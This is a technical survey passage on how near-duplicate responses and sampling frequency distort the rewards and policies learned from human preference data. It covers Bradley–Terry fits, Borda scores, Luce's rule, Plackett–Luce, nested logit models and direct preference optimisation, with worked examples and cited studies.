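The function $f(t) = \sum_z q(z)\,\sigma(t - r(z))$ increases with $t$. By the equation, the Borda score of $y$ equals $f(r(y))$. Since $f$ is the same for all responses, a response with a higher Borda score always has a higher reward.

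Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it, as did others. All of them assumed that a Bradley–Terry model had generated the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the ranking result in roughly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell brought it into RLHF in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), assuming that the developer picks pairs uniformly at random. They credit similar earlier results to Rajkumar and Agarwal. Munos, Valko and colleagues prove the average-win-rate equation in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) for responses sampled independently from any distribution, which is the version needed for data sampled from a language model.

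Siththaranjan and colleagues studied the reward learned when the data leave out something that influences the annotators, such as who they are. They call this hidden context. They also show that the Borda score can be read as an average percentile. If each annotator always picks the response they value more, the Borda score of $y$ is the share of candidates an annotator values less than $y$, counting ties as half, averaged over the annotators.

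A response's percentile depends on which other responses it is compared with. In the example of the day trip from London, an annotator who likes Bath best, then Oxford, then Brighton places Oxford at the 50th percentile when there is one response per town. If 60% of the responses recommend Brighton and 20% recommend each of the other towns, Oxford rises to the 70th percentile for this annotator and falls to the 30th for an annotator with the opposite ranking. Neither annotator's preferences have changed, but Oxford's average percentile moves if there are more annotators of one kind than the other.

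Siththaranjan and colleagues confirmed in an artificial experiment that a fitted reward behaves this way. The candidates were numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, a candidate's value was the number itself. From 0.8 up, it was twice the number in half of the hidden contexts and zero in the other half, so the average value still equalled the number. The learned reward closely followed the Borda score rather than the average value. By the percentile formula, 0.7 has a Borda score of 0.8 while 0.9 has only 0.5, even though 0.9 is worth more on average.

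### What the penalty changes

With the penalty included, Procaccia and colleagues state the equation as

$$\text{average win rate of } x \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \text{predicted average win rate of } x.$$

Their objective actually gives a slightly different result. It adds up the comparison terms over all pairs of the $m$ candidates without dividing by anything, so setting its derivative to zero gives

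$$\sum_{z} p(x \succ z) \;=\; \lambda\, r(x) + \sum_{z} \sigma\big(r(x) - r(z)\big).$$

Dividing by $m$ to turn the sums into averages changes the reward's coefficient from $\lambda$ to $\lambda/m$. The reward still ranks responses by Borda score, because the right side still increases with $r(x)$. But $m$ includes clones, so adding them weakens the penalty.

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer A to B. Without a penalty, the gap in reward is 0.41. With $\lambda = 1$, it shrinks to 0.13. Adding one exact clone of each response leaves all the average win rates unchanged but raises the gap to 0.20. With the $\lambda$ printed in the theorem, the gap would be about 0.08 both before and after cloning. The effect of cloning disappears as $\lambda$ approaches zero, and it rescales rewards without reordering them, so it is a side issue, but it could confound an experiment on clones.

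The penalty also makes the rewards of all candidates sum to zero, so cloning a bad response raises every reward by the same constant. This technically violates the definition, but a constant shift doesn't affect the predicted choices or the trained policy. When responses are sampled unequally but the penalty still counts each of them once, the coefficient on the reward of $y$ is $\lambda/q(y)$. The penalty then pulls the rewards of rare responses harder toward zero, and the ranking can depart from the Borda order. Siththaranjan and colleagues avoid this by assuming uniform pairs, and Halpern and colleagues by leaving out the penalty.

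### A clone that reverses the ranking

To prove that the standard fit isn't robust, Procaccia and colleagues use three responses and three types of annotator. Every type gives its favourite a reward of $\ln 100$, its second choice $\ln 10$ and its last choice 0. Each annotator therefore picks the better of two responses next to each other in their ranking 91% of the time, and their favourite over their last choice 99% of the time.

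| Annotators | Favourite | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 1 (40%) | a | b | c |
| Type 2 (30%) | c | a | b |
| Type 3 (30%) | b | c | a |

Across the population, a beats b 64% of the time, b beats c 64% of the time, and c beats a 55% of the time. Each annotator has a consistent ranking, but the majority preferences form a cycle. We now add c′, an exact clone of c. The table shows each response's Borda score as a sum of its win rates against all candidates, including ½ for the tie with itself.

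| Response | Score with a, b, c | Score with a, b, c, c′ |
|---|---|---|
| a | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 1.41 | 1.91 |
| c′ | – | 1.91 |

Adding c′ gives each response one more opponent. Response a wins 45% of its comparisons with c′ and b wins 64%, so b overtakes a, even though the annotators still prefer a to b by 64 to 36. The arithmetic is the same as in Tideman's election with five candidates.

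The fitted rewards can match a's average win rate while getting its win rate against each response wrong. Without the clone and with a negligible penalty, a's reward is 0.12 above b's and 0.24 above c's. These gaps imply that a beats b 53% of the time and c 56% of the time, but the true rates are 64% and 45%. The first prediction is 11 percentage points too low and the second is 11 too high, and these errors cancel because b and c are equally common. When the clone makes c twice as common as b, the errors no longer cancel, so the rewards have to change. After refitting, b's reward is 0.10 above a's.

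Munos and colleagues generalize this by proving that if the best Bradley–Terry fit is wrong about even one pair, some other distribution over the same responses leads to different rewards. In the proof, they make one response in that pair more common, so the original fit's errors on comparisons with the other response no longer average to zero.

In the counterexample, the clone raises c's share of the comparisons from a third to a half. A smaller increase would do. If c has share $s$ and a and b split the rest equally, a's lead over b is

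$$0.139\,(1 - s) - 0.189\,s,$$

which reaches zero at $s \approx 0.425$. So the order flips once c makes up more than about 42.5% of the candidates an opponent is drawn from. The Brighton answers in the London example are well past that point. However common c becomes, though, it never comes first itself, because b beats it in a straight comparison.

The cycle was chosen to give a simple proof, but the same switch can occur with a neural network. Procaccia and colleagues simulated annotators with similarly circular preferences among descriptions of Paris. When they added descriptions about food, the top topic under a reward fitted the standard way changed from romance to art.

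### When sampling makes no difference

If all the annotators had been of type 1, copying c would have left the fitted reward gaps at $\ln 10$ between a and b and between b and c. The Borda scores would still have changed, with b's average win rate rising from 50% to 60% because c′ gave it a second weak opponent. But the average predicted for b from those rewards would have risen by exactly as much, so the same rewards would still fit.

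Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show why. They rewrite the Bradley–Terry loss as a constant plus a weighted sum over pairs,

$$L(r) = C + \sum_{\{y,z\}} w(y,z)\; \mathrm{KL}\Big(p(y \succ z)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big)\Big),$$

where $w(y,z)$ grows with how often the pair is compared, and the divergence measures how far the predicted win rate is from the true one. No divergence can be negative. If some reward function predicts all the pairs correctly, every divergence is zero, and no choice of weights can favour a different answer. The weights matter only when the fit has to make some pairs worse to make others better. So if all annotators share one Bradley–Terry model, the unpenalised fit recovers the same reward gaps under any sampling that keeps the responses connected through comparisons.

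Clones can change the reward gaps only if the model is wrong somewhere. The obvious cause is disagreement among annotators, because a mixture of Bradley–Terry models is usually not itself a Bradley–Terry model. The model can also be wrong because a single annotator's errors don't follow the logistic curve, or because the reward network is too limited to represent the true rewards and has to fit some pairs worse to fit others better. Pukdee and colleagues add that the Bradley–Terry model may fit badly if developers make the preferred response by editing the rejected one.

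Even when the reward model is misspecified, clones cannot always reverse a ranking. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if hidden context acts like random noise of the same kind on every response, the learned reward ranks responses by their average value. They assume uniform sampling, but the argument carries over to other distributions. Under this noise, the response with the higher average value does at least as well against every opponent, so its average win rate is higher whatever the mix of opponents. Clones can therefore change the gaps between rewards but not their order. Cloning a response can reverse the order of two responses only if the lower-ranked one does better against the cloned response than the higher-ranked one does. In the counterexample, b does better than a against c because the annotators who rank a last mostly choose b over c.

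Collecting more comparisons doesn't correct a model that doesn't match the preferences. Pukdee and colleagues altered a set of artificial preferences that followed a Bradley–Terry model so that they no longer followed it but still had the same best-fitting rewards. With about 131,000 comparisons, the learned rewards were close to the target in both cases, but the predicted win rates were off by an average of 2.8 percentage points for the original preferences and 6.6 for the altered ones. Because of this remaining error, a change in sampling can change the rewards, though the experiment did not vary how often each response appeared.

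All this assumes that the developer picks pairs without looking at which response wins. Developers also commonly draw $N$ responses, keep the best one, and record it as preferred to some other response. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) find in *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* that the reward learned from such data depends on $N$ and on the distribution the responses came from. When the rejected response is drawn independently, the reward still ranks responses correctly.

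In the London example, suppose the judge always prefers Bath to Oxford and Oxford to Brighton, and the developer keeps the better of two draws and pairs it with a fresh third draw. Each town's reward is then the logarithm of the ratio of its frequency among the kept responses to its frequency among fresh ones. If the towns are equally common, Oxford ends up 1.10 above Brighton and Bath 0.51 above Oxford. If Brighton makes up 60% of the responses, those gaps shrink to 0.85 and 0.25. The frequency of an answer therefore changes the rewards even with only one judge and no disagreement.

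### More wordings or a larger share

Adding a near-duplicate affects the Borda scores only if it makes similar responses appear in a larger share of comparisons. This happens in the formal definitions, where every pair in the candidate set counts equally, so adding c′ means every candidate is compared with c-like responses more often. A language model's probabilities add up to one however many wordings it uses, so a new wording need not make c-like responses more common.

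Suppose a model recommends Oxford 20% of the time, always in the same words, and a new version uses two wordings 10% of the time each. A Brighton response still meets an Oxford response in 20% of its comparisons and wins them as often as before. If $c$ splits into exact clones $c_1$ and $c_2$ with $q(c_1) + q(c_2) = q(c)$, then for any rival $y$

$$q(c_1)\,p(y \succ c_1) + q(c_2)\,p(y \succ c_2) = q(c)\,p(y \succ c),$$

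and no Borda score changes. Near-duplicates make only a small difference. If the second wording lies at distance $d$ from the first, the score of $y$ changes by at most $q(c_2)\,Kd/4$. With the earlier values of $K = 2$ and $d = 0.1$, and a 10% share for the second wording, that is half a percentage point. Splitting can still matter through the penalty, which counts each wording separately.

If the model instead starts recommending Oxford 40% of the time, every town's score moves toward its win rate against Oxford, even if all the Oxford responses are identical. The harm therefore depends on an answer's total share of the comparisons, not on how many ways it is phrased. Halpern and colleagues warn that a fit sensitive to clones can treat the number of variants of an answer as meaningful. This is accurate when each variant adds a candidate to a set in which all candidates count equally, as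 in the definitions.

Deduplication by exact match removes the effect of exact clones but leaves answers with varied phrasing overrepresented. Suppose that of 100 sampled responses, 60 recommend Brighton in 60 different wordings, 20 recommend Bath in 20 wordings, and 20 recommend Oxford in identical words. If the developer deletes exact copies and then pairs the remaining 81 responses at random, Brighton's share rises from 60% to 74% and Oxford's falls from 20% to about 1%. The shares now depend on the number of wordings, which made no difference before the deletion. Pooling the comparisons of exact copies has the same effect if each pooled response then counts once, as the definition of exact independence requires.

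### Whether frequency should count

One could object that a reward should take into account how often the model gives each answer. If a model recommends Brighton 60% of the time, an average weighted toward Brighton measures how often people would prefer a response to what the model now gives them, which a developer trying to improve that model may well want to know. It also makes sense to learn most about the comparisons that will matter in use. For best-of-N data, Pukdee and colleagues recommend choosing a distribution of candidates that puts weight between the responses whose comparison matters most at test time.

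Pukdee and colleagues trained reward models on 10,000 comparisons from each of four datasets and tested them all on UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82% of the time, compared with 74% for the one trained on Anthropic's data and 75% for one trained on another safety dataset. This gives some support to matching training data to its use in general, but it doesn't show that the natural frequency of repeated answers helps, because the datasets differ in their prompts as well as their responses.

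Halpern and colleagues reply that the number of variants of an answer reflects the sampling and filtering process as much as human preference. Brighton's 60% comes from the model, and a different sampling temperature or a rule that keeps the best of 16 responses would change it without involving the annotators.

If 50 forum users independently give the same advice, the repetition is some evidence that the advice is popular. But the standard fit treats the 50 copies as opponents for the other responses, not as 50 votes for the advice. In the counterexample, cloning c helped b, the response that beats c, and left c in last place among the original three. A developer who wanted to reward popular advice would need another method.

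A reward that ignored how often the model gives each answer would not lose that information. Policy training starts from the reference policy's probabilities, so an answer the model already favours keeps an advantage. A reward measured against the model's current responses also goes out of date once training changes those responses. For example, Anthropic's roughly weekly change of models would have changed the mix of responses each answer was compared with, even if the annotators' preferences stayed the same.

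The harder problem in removing the effect of frequency is choosing which weights to use instead, since any average win rate depends on how the responses are weighted. Giving each town equal weight seems fair in the London example, but a trip to Brighton for the beach and a trip to Brighton for the Royal Pavilion could count as one answer or two. If they count as two, Brighton gets half the weight among three towns. A defender of the model's original weights could fairly object that this choice also comes from the developer and not from the annotators.

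## What happens when near-duplicates are offered in the same choice

Some developers show annotators three or more responses and ask for the best one. Near-duplicates shown together then take votes from each other, as they do under plurality voting. This can't happen when annotators compare only two responses at a time.

Preference learning for language models has used this kind of feedback from the start. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, asked labellers to pick the best of four continuations of a text, so that each reading of the prompt yielded more than one comparison. They note that similar outputs play a large role in their training because the samples come from a single policy. After training on 5,000 such choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original's 86% of the time, but that result doesn't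 isolate how the similar samples affected the reward. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF and IIA*, point to another source of such choices: software that suggests several replies to a human agent and learns from the one the agent picks. Annotators for the Community Alignment dataset also choose among four responses, although its sampling method makes near-duplicates less likely.

### Luce's rule and the two buses

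The usual model for such choices is Luce's rule, which the psychologist R. Duncan Luce published in 1959. If $S$ is the slate, the chance that an annotator picks $y$ is

$$P(y \mid S) = \frac{e^{r(y)}}{\sum_{z \in S} e^{r(z)}}.$$

With two responses, this is the Bradley–Terry model. With more than two, it also assumes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means the probability of choosing $y$ divided by the probability of choosing $z$ is $e^{r(y)-r(z)}$, whatever other responses are offered.

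The standard counterexample to Luce's rule involves buses. In the lecture slides *Nested logit*, Bierlaire supposes that travellers care only about travel time and that the car and the bus take equally long, so half should take the car. If the bus company paints some of its buses red and the rest blue, and a modeller lists the colours as separate options, Luce's rule gives each of the three options a third. The paint alone raises the predicted share of bus travellers from a half to two-thirds. A sensible model would keep the car at a half and give each colour a quarter. The economist Gérard Debreu first raised the objection in 1960, using two recordings of the same piece of music, as Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026) recount in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*. Xu and colleagues give a text version in which a model guesses someone's favourite pet from the options "dog", "cat" and "feline".

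The rule fails here because, like the Bradley–Terry model, it assumes that the errors for different options are independent. Someone who happens to dislike buses today will dislike buses of both colours, so the errors for the two are correlated.

### A vote split between paraphrases

The transport modeller predicts choices from known values, whereas the developer in preference learning infers rewards from observed choices, so the same assumption leads to wrong rewards instead of wrong predictions.

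Suppose, as in the plurality example, that 60% of annotators favour answer a and 40% favour answer b, and that the slate also contains a′, a paraphrase of a. If annotators don't care about the wording, the choices are 30% for a, 30% for a′ and 40% for b. To match these shares, Luce's rule needs

$$r(b) - r(a) = \ln\frac{40}{30} \approx 0.29,$$

which puts b first. Comparisons between a and b alone would have put a first, by $\ln(60/40) \approx 0.41$. With $k$ wordings of a on the slate, a's lead is $\ln 1.5 - \ln k$, so each doubling of the wordings costs it another 0.69.

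Pairwise comparisons would be safe here, because a Bradley–Terry model fits all three pairs exactly. The split doesn't require annotators to disagree, since the shares would be the same if every annotator had a 60% chance on a given day of favouring the idea in response *a*, whichever way it was worded.

Vote splitting requires the annotators to be nearly indifferent between the two wordings. If all of them found a slightly better phrased than a′, 60% would choose a, none would choose a′ and 40% would choose b. Answer a would keep its lead, but a′ would get a far lower reward than b, although 60% of annotators prefer a′ to b. This also violates robustness to approximate clones.

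### When popular answers lose

Xu and colleagues study this failure in a "dichotomy model" with two kinds of message and two kinds of people. Each person values every message of their own kind at 1 and every other message at 0, and picks at random among the messages they value most on the slate. A base model samples each slate independently, and the fitted reward has one value for each kind of message.

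Let $p$ be the share of people who prefer the first kind, $s$ the share of the base model's messages that are of the first kind, and $n$ the size of the slate. Xu and colleagues prove that, for $n \ge 3$, if

$$p < \frac{s - s^{n}}{1 - s^{n} - (1-s)^{n}},$$

then the trained policy's probability of producing the first kind goes to zero as the dataset grows. They prove the same for direct preference optimisation.

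The right side is the first kind's average share of the places on slates that contain both kinds, since slates with only one kind give no information about which kind is better. If that share is larger than the first kind's share of wins on those slates, each of its messages looks worse than average. For pairs, the right side is always one half, because a mixed pair has one message of each kind, so the majority wins. For larger slates it moves toward $s$, so a base model that already favours the popular kind makes the failure more likely.

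In the simulations, 60% of people prefer the first kind and the base model produces it 80% of the time. The threshold is 0.5 for pairs, exactly 0.6 for slates of three and about 0.66 for slates of four, so four is the smallest size at which the theorem applies. The trained policies consistently produced the first kind with pairs and enough data, but the second kind with larger slates, even though most people prefer the first.

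A reversal this complete depends on how Xu and colleagues set up policy training. Their objective multiplies the reward by the number of recorded choices, so the penalty for departing from the base model becomes relatively weaker as data accumulate. With slates of four, the fitted reward favours the second kind by only about 0.30. At a fixed $\beta = 1$, the policy would still produce the first kind 75% of the time, down from 80%, whereas rewards fitted to pairs would have raised it to 86%. Training on slates of four moves the policy in the wrong direction under either penalty, but the unpopular kind dominates only when the penalty is weak.

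Xu and colleagues also tested the effect on a neural reward model built on a small version of Google's PaLM 2. They used one question, whether Oppenheimer won a Nobel Prize, and sampled short answers from GPT-3.5 and fuller ones from GPT-4. GPT-4 also simulated the annotators, with instructions to look for a concise answer 30% of the time and an informative one 70% of the time. They built two training sets, one of 800 pairs with an answer from each model, and one of 800 slates with one answer from GPT-3.5 and three from GPT-4.

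The simulated annotators chose a GPT-4 answer about 70% of the time in both sets. Under Luce's rule, going from one GPT-4 answer to three should have raised that to about 88%. The reward model trained on pairs picked the preferred answer in about 70% of test pairs. The one trained on slates of four did worse than chance and tended to score GPT-3.5's answers higher. Simple arithmetic predicts this, since 70% split three ways is 23% for each GPT-4 answer, against 30% for the single GPT-3.5 answer. (Xu and colleagues' own illustration has the arithmetic backwards. They write that two extra informative answers would raise a concise answer's chance from 2/5 to 2/3 under the rule, when it would fall to 2/11.)

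The experiment shows that the problem still occurs in a real network, which doesn't correct for the similarity of the three answers. It can't show how often the problem occurs, because Xu and colleagues designed the slates to be lopsided and the annotators to be of two types.

Some training methods can favour repeated answers even when annotators compare only two answers at a time. Inclusive learning, which aims to reflect the spread of opinion rather than find the best answer, uses the logarithm of a text's probability as its reward. Suppose there are two kinds of message, and 60% of people prefer the first. Each message of the first kind should then be 1.5 times as probable as each message of the second. The first kind gets 60% of the total probability if there are ten messages of each kind, but only 13% if there are ten of the first and 100 of the second. Xu and colleagues prove a similar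 result for sequence likelihood calibration, another method that compares the probabilities of whole texts. They expect both methods to favour long answers, because an idea that takes a thousand words has many more equivalent wordings than one that takes ten.

### Three ways to use the same slate

The effect of a near-duplicate depends on how much of the annotator's judgment the developer records and how the developer fits rewards to it. Suppose annotators rank a, a′ and b, ordering a and a′ at random relative to each other. The table shows a's fitted reward minus b's, ignoring the penalty on large rewards.

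| Treatment | Slate of a and b | Slate of a, a′ and b |
|---|---|---|
| Top choice only, Luce's rule | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Full ranking, broken into all pairs | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Full ranking, Plackett–Luce model | 0.41 | 0.69 |

**Top choice only.** Using only the top choice splits the vote between near-duplicates. *STAIF* (2026), a method for teaching models to follow complex instructions, uses a loss of this kind, which compares one preferred response with all the others at once. Xu and colleagues suggest that converting each slate into several pairwise choices might be more robust. That depends on which pairs the developer can recover. If the data contain only the top choice, the developer can pair it with each response it beat, but then a beats b on 30% of slates and loses to b on 40%, so a's fitted lead over b is still −0.29. The annotators who chose a′ also prefer a to b, but the data don't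 record this.

**All pairs.** A full ranking records every voter's preference between a and b, so when the rankings are split into pairs, a beats b 60% of the time. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a study of reward learning for robots, calls this splitting "breaking" the ranking, and OpenAI did it with InstructGPT's slates of four to nine responses. The near-duplicate then matters only as an extra opponent for the other responses, which does no harm in this example. *Beyond Pairwise* (Tang and Feng, 2025) reports that many academic studies keep only the highest- and lowest-scoring responses on each slate. In the example, that gives a 30 wins over b for every 20 losses, so its lead is again 0.41.

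The **Plackett–Luce** model treats a ranking as a series of choices under Luce's rule. The annotator picks the best response, then the best of those left, and so on. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) calls the model a natural fit for training methods that rank many responses to each prompt. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) builds on a version of direct preference optimisation that uses this model.

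The first choice splits the vote between a and a′, as before. But everyone who picked one of them then picks the other over b, and the model counts this repeated preference as new evidence. Annotators who put b first add no matching evidence for b, because their second choice is between a and a′. The repeated evidence raises a's lead over b by more than the split lowers it, so the lead grows from 0.41 to 0.69.

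Near-duplicates can therefore also reverse a majority under Plackett–Luce, but in favour of the repeated answer. The model ranks an answer offered in two wordings first if more than four-ninths of annotators prefer it, so 45% support is enough. With three wordings, the threshold falls to about 41%. A developer who moves from top choices to full rankings gains information, but could also go from penalising repeated answers to favouring them.

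Tang and Feng trained three language models on single-best choices and top-$k$ choices, where an annotator ranks only the best $k$ responses. They found consistent improvements over pairwise methods on general benchmarks. These benchmarks measure overall quality, so the gains don't show whether repeated answers distorted the rewards.

### Letting similar responses share their errors

Transport researchers dealt with the buses by changing the model. The nested logit puts similar options in a group, or nest, whose members share part of their error. A parameter $\tau$ between 0 and 1 sets how separate they are. If a and a′ form a nest and have equal rewards, the chance of picking either one is

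$$P(a \text{ or } a') = \frac{2^{\tau} e^{r(a)}}{2^{\tau} e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}}.$$

At $\tau = 1$ the model is Luce's rule. As $\tau$ approaches 0, the two wordings count as one option. Fitting the model to the 60–40 split gives $a$ a lead of $\ln 1.5 - \tau \ln 2$, which is positive only if $\tau$ is below about 0.58. *Logit models relaxing the iid hypothesis*, a guide to software for fitting these models, notes that the independence assumption still holds within a nest, but not between options in different nests.

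To use this model, a developer has to decide which responses belong together and find the right value of $\tau$. They can estimate $\tau$ from the data only if some slates leave out a′. If every slate contains a, a′ and b, every value of $\tau$ fits the shares of 30%, 30% and 40% perfectly, each with a different reward gap.

A correlated probit model avoids fixed groups by treating the options' values as jointly normal and estimating the correlation between each pair. *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) proves that pairwise comparisons can't reveal these correlations, however many are collected. For example, if all options have the same average value, every pair splits 50–50 whatever the correlations. Choices of the best of three are enough to estimate them. Near-duplicates can split votes in such choices, but the same choices can reveal which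 responses are near-duplicates if the developer fits a model that allows for them.

Cherapanamjeri and colleagues tested their probit model on ratings and rankings of sushi, jokes and films, not on chatbot responses. In the fitted model, *Spider-Man* and its sequel were strongly correlated. The two dishes that would best serve a group were two kinds of tuna according to the ordinary logit, and tuna and sea urchin according to the probit. But the probit was only modestly better at predicting people's choices. On one set of sushi rankings it was right 68% of the time, against 65% to 66% for the logit, and on the film data the two were about equal.

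Tang and Feng list nested logit and probit among the models that could replace Luce's rule in preference training, but they train with neither. Bakshi and colleagues fit a nested logit to 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. Their smallest nests hold versions of one model, the next hold the different sizes in one generation, and the largest hold models from one company. For votes between versions of the same model, the log-odds were 1.37 times as large as a single score per model implies, although these pairs also produced more ties. That corresponds to a $\tau$ of 0.73, which would still leave b ahead by 0.10 in the example. Two paraphrases should share more of their error than two versions of a model do, so they would need a lower $\tau$.

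Votes on pairs can't show where a near-copy's votes come from when there are more than two answers, so Bakshi and colleagues also gave language-model judges sets of three. Pooled over prompts, near-copies took votes mostly from their twins, shifting the log-odds between the twin and the third answer by 0.10. An exact copy that took half of its twin's votes and none from the third answer would shift them by 0.69. Within single prompts, the effect was smaller and was clear for only two of the four judges. This within-prompt result is more relevant because a reward model scores responses to a given prompt. It suggests that Luce's rule may be less wrong for answers from related models than for the paraphrases in the example.

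Developers can also avoid the split by letting annotators accept more than one response. Malaysian participants in *Hidden Consensus* (2026) could accept any of three responses to a prompt, and they accepted exactly one in only 90 of 315 cases. In the 60–40 example, annotators who accepted every wording of their favourite answer would give a and a′ 60% each and b 40%. However, developers could no longer tell from the data which of two accepted responses an annotator likes better.

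## How near-duplicates affect the trained policy

A change in the learned reward matters to users only if it changes what the model writes. Halpern and colleagues warn that a reward with good properties need not produce a policy that has them. The closed form for the ideal policy, $\pi^{*}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)}$, shows how the two are connected. For any two responses,

$$\frac{\pi^{*}(y)}{\pi^{*}(z)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z)}\; e^{\beta\,(r(y)-r(z))}.$$

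Here $\beta$ is an inverse temperature, so a larger $\beta$ means a weaker penalty for leaving the reference policy. Near-duplicates can affect either factor on the right-hand side. Copies in the training comparisons can change the rewards, and extra wordings of an answer can change the answer's probability under the reference policy.

### Small changes in reward, large changes in policy

Suppose a's reward is 0.1 above b's and $\beta = 10$. Training then multiplies a's odds against b by $e^{1} \approx 2.72$. If near-duplicates in the data change the reward gap to −0.1, the multiplier becomes $e^{-1} \approx 0.37$. When the reference policy produces a and b equally often, a's share of their joint probability falls from 73% to 27%. At $\beta = 1$, the same change in reward would lower a's share only from about 52% to 48%.

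In the earlier three-response counterexample, adding an exact clone of c changed a's reward lead over b from 0.12 to −0.10. This change would have little effect on a cautiously trained policy, but it would reverse which answer an aggressively trained one prefers. It would also be hard to detect by testing the reward model, because with either gap the model predicts that annotators choose between a and b almost at random.

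A copied response can affect how the trained model chooses among other responses, even if the model almost never produces the copied one. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) prove in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that RLHF can choose a policy far worse for the average annotator than another policy that is just as close to the reference policy. In their proof, most annotators like response c best and slightly prefer a to b, while a small minority likes only b. So many comparisons include c that the rewards of a and b depend almost entirely on how often each beats c, and b does so slightly more often because of the minority. The reference policy gives c almost no probability, so the trained policy has to choose between a and b, and it chooses b because b has the higher reward.

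Adding copies of one response can reverse the learned ranking of two others. Suppose 95% of annotators value response c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0, while the other 5% value b at 1 and a and c at 0. Their choices follow Bradley–Terry models whose reward gaps are five times the gaps in value. Annotators then prefer a to b 69% of the time, and a's average value is almost four times b's. But b beats c 5.6% of the time and a beats c only 4.2% of the time, so b gets the higher learned reward when there are about 30 copies of c and one each of a and b. Gölz and colleagues note that copying c is equivalent to sampling it more often.

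The example requires thirty copies, which is a lot, and a reference policy that avoids the response that fills the dataset. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when the compared responses come from the reference policy. Responses collected from older models will differ from those of the current reference policy, though probably not by as much as in the example.

### Adding up the wordings

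Users mostly care whether the model recommends Oxford, not which sentence it uses to do so. The probability of an answer $A$ is the sum over its wordings. If they all have the same reward $r_A$, then

$$\pi^{*}(A) \;\propto\; \sum_{y \in A} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{\beta r(y)} \;=\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(A)\,e^{\beta r_A}.$$

For a given starting probability of recommending a city, the number of wordings doesn't affect the city's total probability after training. The earlier model recommends Brighton 60% of the time and Oxford and Bath 20% each. Suppose Oxford's reward is one unit above the others, with $\beta = 1$. If the model has one way of recommending Oxford, training raises that response from 20% to about 40%. If it has ten ways, each with 2%, training raises each to about 4%, so Oxford's total is still about 40%.

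The result is different if the reference policy is uniform over a list of strings. With one string per town, Oxford gets 58% after training. With ten Oxford strings and one for each of the other towns, it gets 93%, although the rewards are the same. Each added string increases Oxford's total reference probability, which a paraphrase doesn't do in a language model. Theoretical work often assumes a uniform reference policy to simplify the algebra, so a simulation that does the same can show a cloned answer gaining probability for a reason that wouldn't apply to a real model. Repeats don't cause this problem if the strings are fresh samples from the model, because they reproduce the model's own probabilities.

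Halpern and colleagues say that adding near-duplicates can change the total probability of a cluster of similar responses. For a language model with fixed reference probabilities, this can happen only if the rewards change.

Uneven rewards within a cluster can also affect the policy. Suppose a reward model scores half the wordings of an answer 0.1 too high and half 0.1 too low. At $\beta = 10$, if the wordings start out equally likely, the errors multiply the answer's total weight by the average of 2.72 and 0.37, which is 1.54. The answer gains weight even though the errors average to zero, because the exponential raises the weight of the overrated wordings more than it lowers the weight of the underrated ones. An answer with a single wording might gain more than this or lose weight, depending on its one error.

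### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) has no separate reward model, but this doesn't protect it from clones. It uses the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$\hat r(y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

in place of the reward. If the policy can give any probability to any response, every possible set of rewards corresponds to some policy, up to a constant. Searching over policies is then the same as searching over rewards. The best policy under DPO is the one a developer would get by fitting an unpenalised reward and optimising it perfectly, so any change that near-duplicates make to the reward appears in the policy at full strength.

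*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) proves that, with enough data, the ratio of a response's probability under the DPO-trained policy to its reference probability gives the same ranking as a fitted reward. Both rank responses by their sampling-weighted Borda scores. In the paper's example, half the annotators give three responses rewards of 6, 1 and 4, and the other half give them 3, 9 and 4. The first two responses are equally common. Raising the third response's share of the data from 2% to 4% makes DPO rank the first response above the second, although the second has the higher average reward.

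The extra copies reverse the ranking of the first two responses but change the policy only slightly. Annotators are almost evenly split between the two, and at $\beta = 10$ the copies raise the first response's odds multiplier only from about 0.96 to 1.01. If the third response made up half the data, the multiplier would be about 2.9. A reversed ranking can therefore make a small change in the policy look larger than it is.

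Shirali and colleagues examined how often sampling changes the ranking of answers to real survey questions. They estimated rewards for political groups from 1,519 Pew Research Center questions and calculated Borda scores under different sampling distributions. Changing the distribution could alter the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of those 306 questions, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability was enough to change the ranking. Adding two copies of one option to a five-option question would move about that much, though not necessarily in the direction that changes the ranking. For the other 80% of questions, no amount of copying would have changed the ranking.

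Chen, He and colleagues (2026), in *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment*, prove that the DPO policy is the same under every sampling distribution only if one Bradley–Terry model describes the preferences exactly. The policy must also be flexible enough to represent the answer. Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, give an example where the policy is not flexible enough. Three responses have rewards of 2, 3 and 1, and the reference policy is uniform. Training can adjust only one number, which multiplies the first response's weight by some factor and divides the second's by the same factor. If nearly all comparisons are between the first and third responses, DPO fits them by raising the first response's weight. This lowers the probability of the second response, which is the best, and the average reward falls below that of the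 reference policy.

Near-duplicates could produce such a dataset by making the best response rare. If the other two responses are equally common and pairs are drawn at random, the reversal happens once the best response makes up less than about 12% of the candidates, as when there is one copy of it and four of each of the others. Two-stage RLHF with the correct reward would not lower the average reward here, so in this respect DPO is more vulnerable to near-duplicates. But a policy with one adjustable number is far simpler than a language model, and the example is little guide to how large the effect would be in practice.

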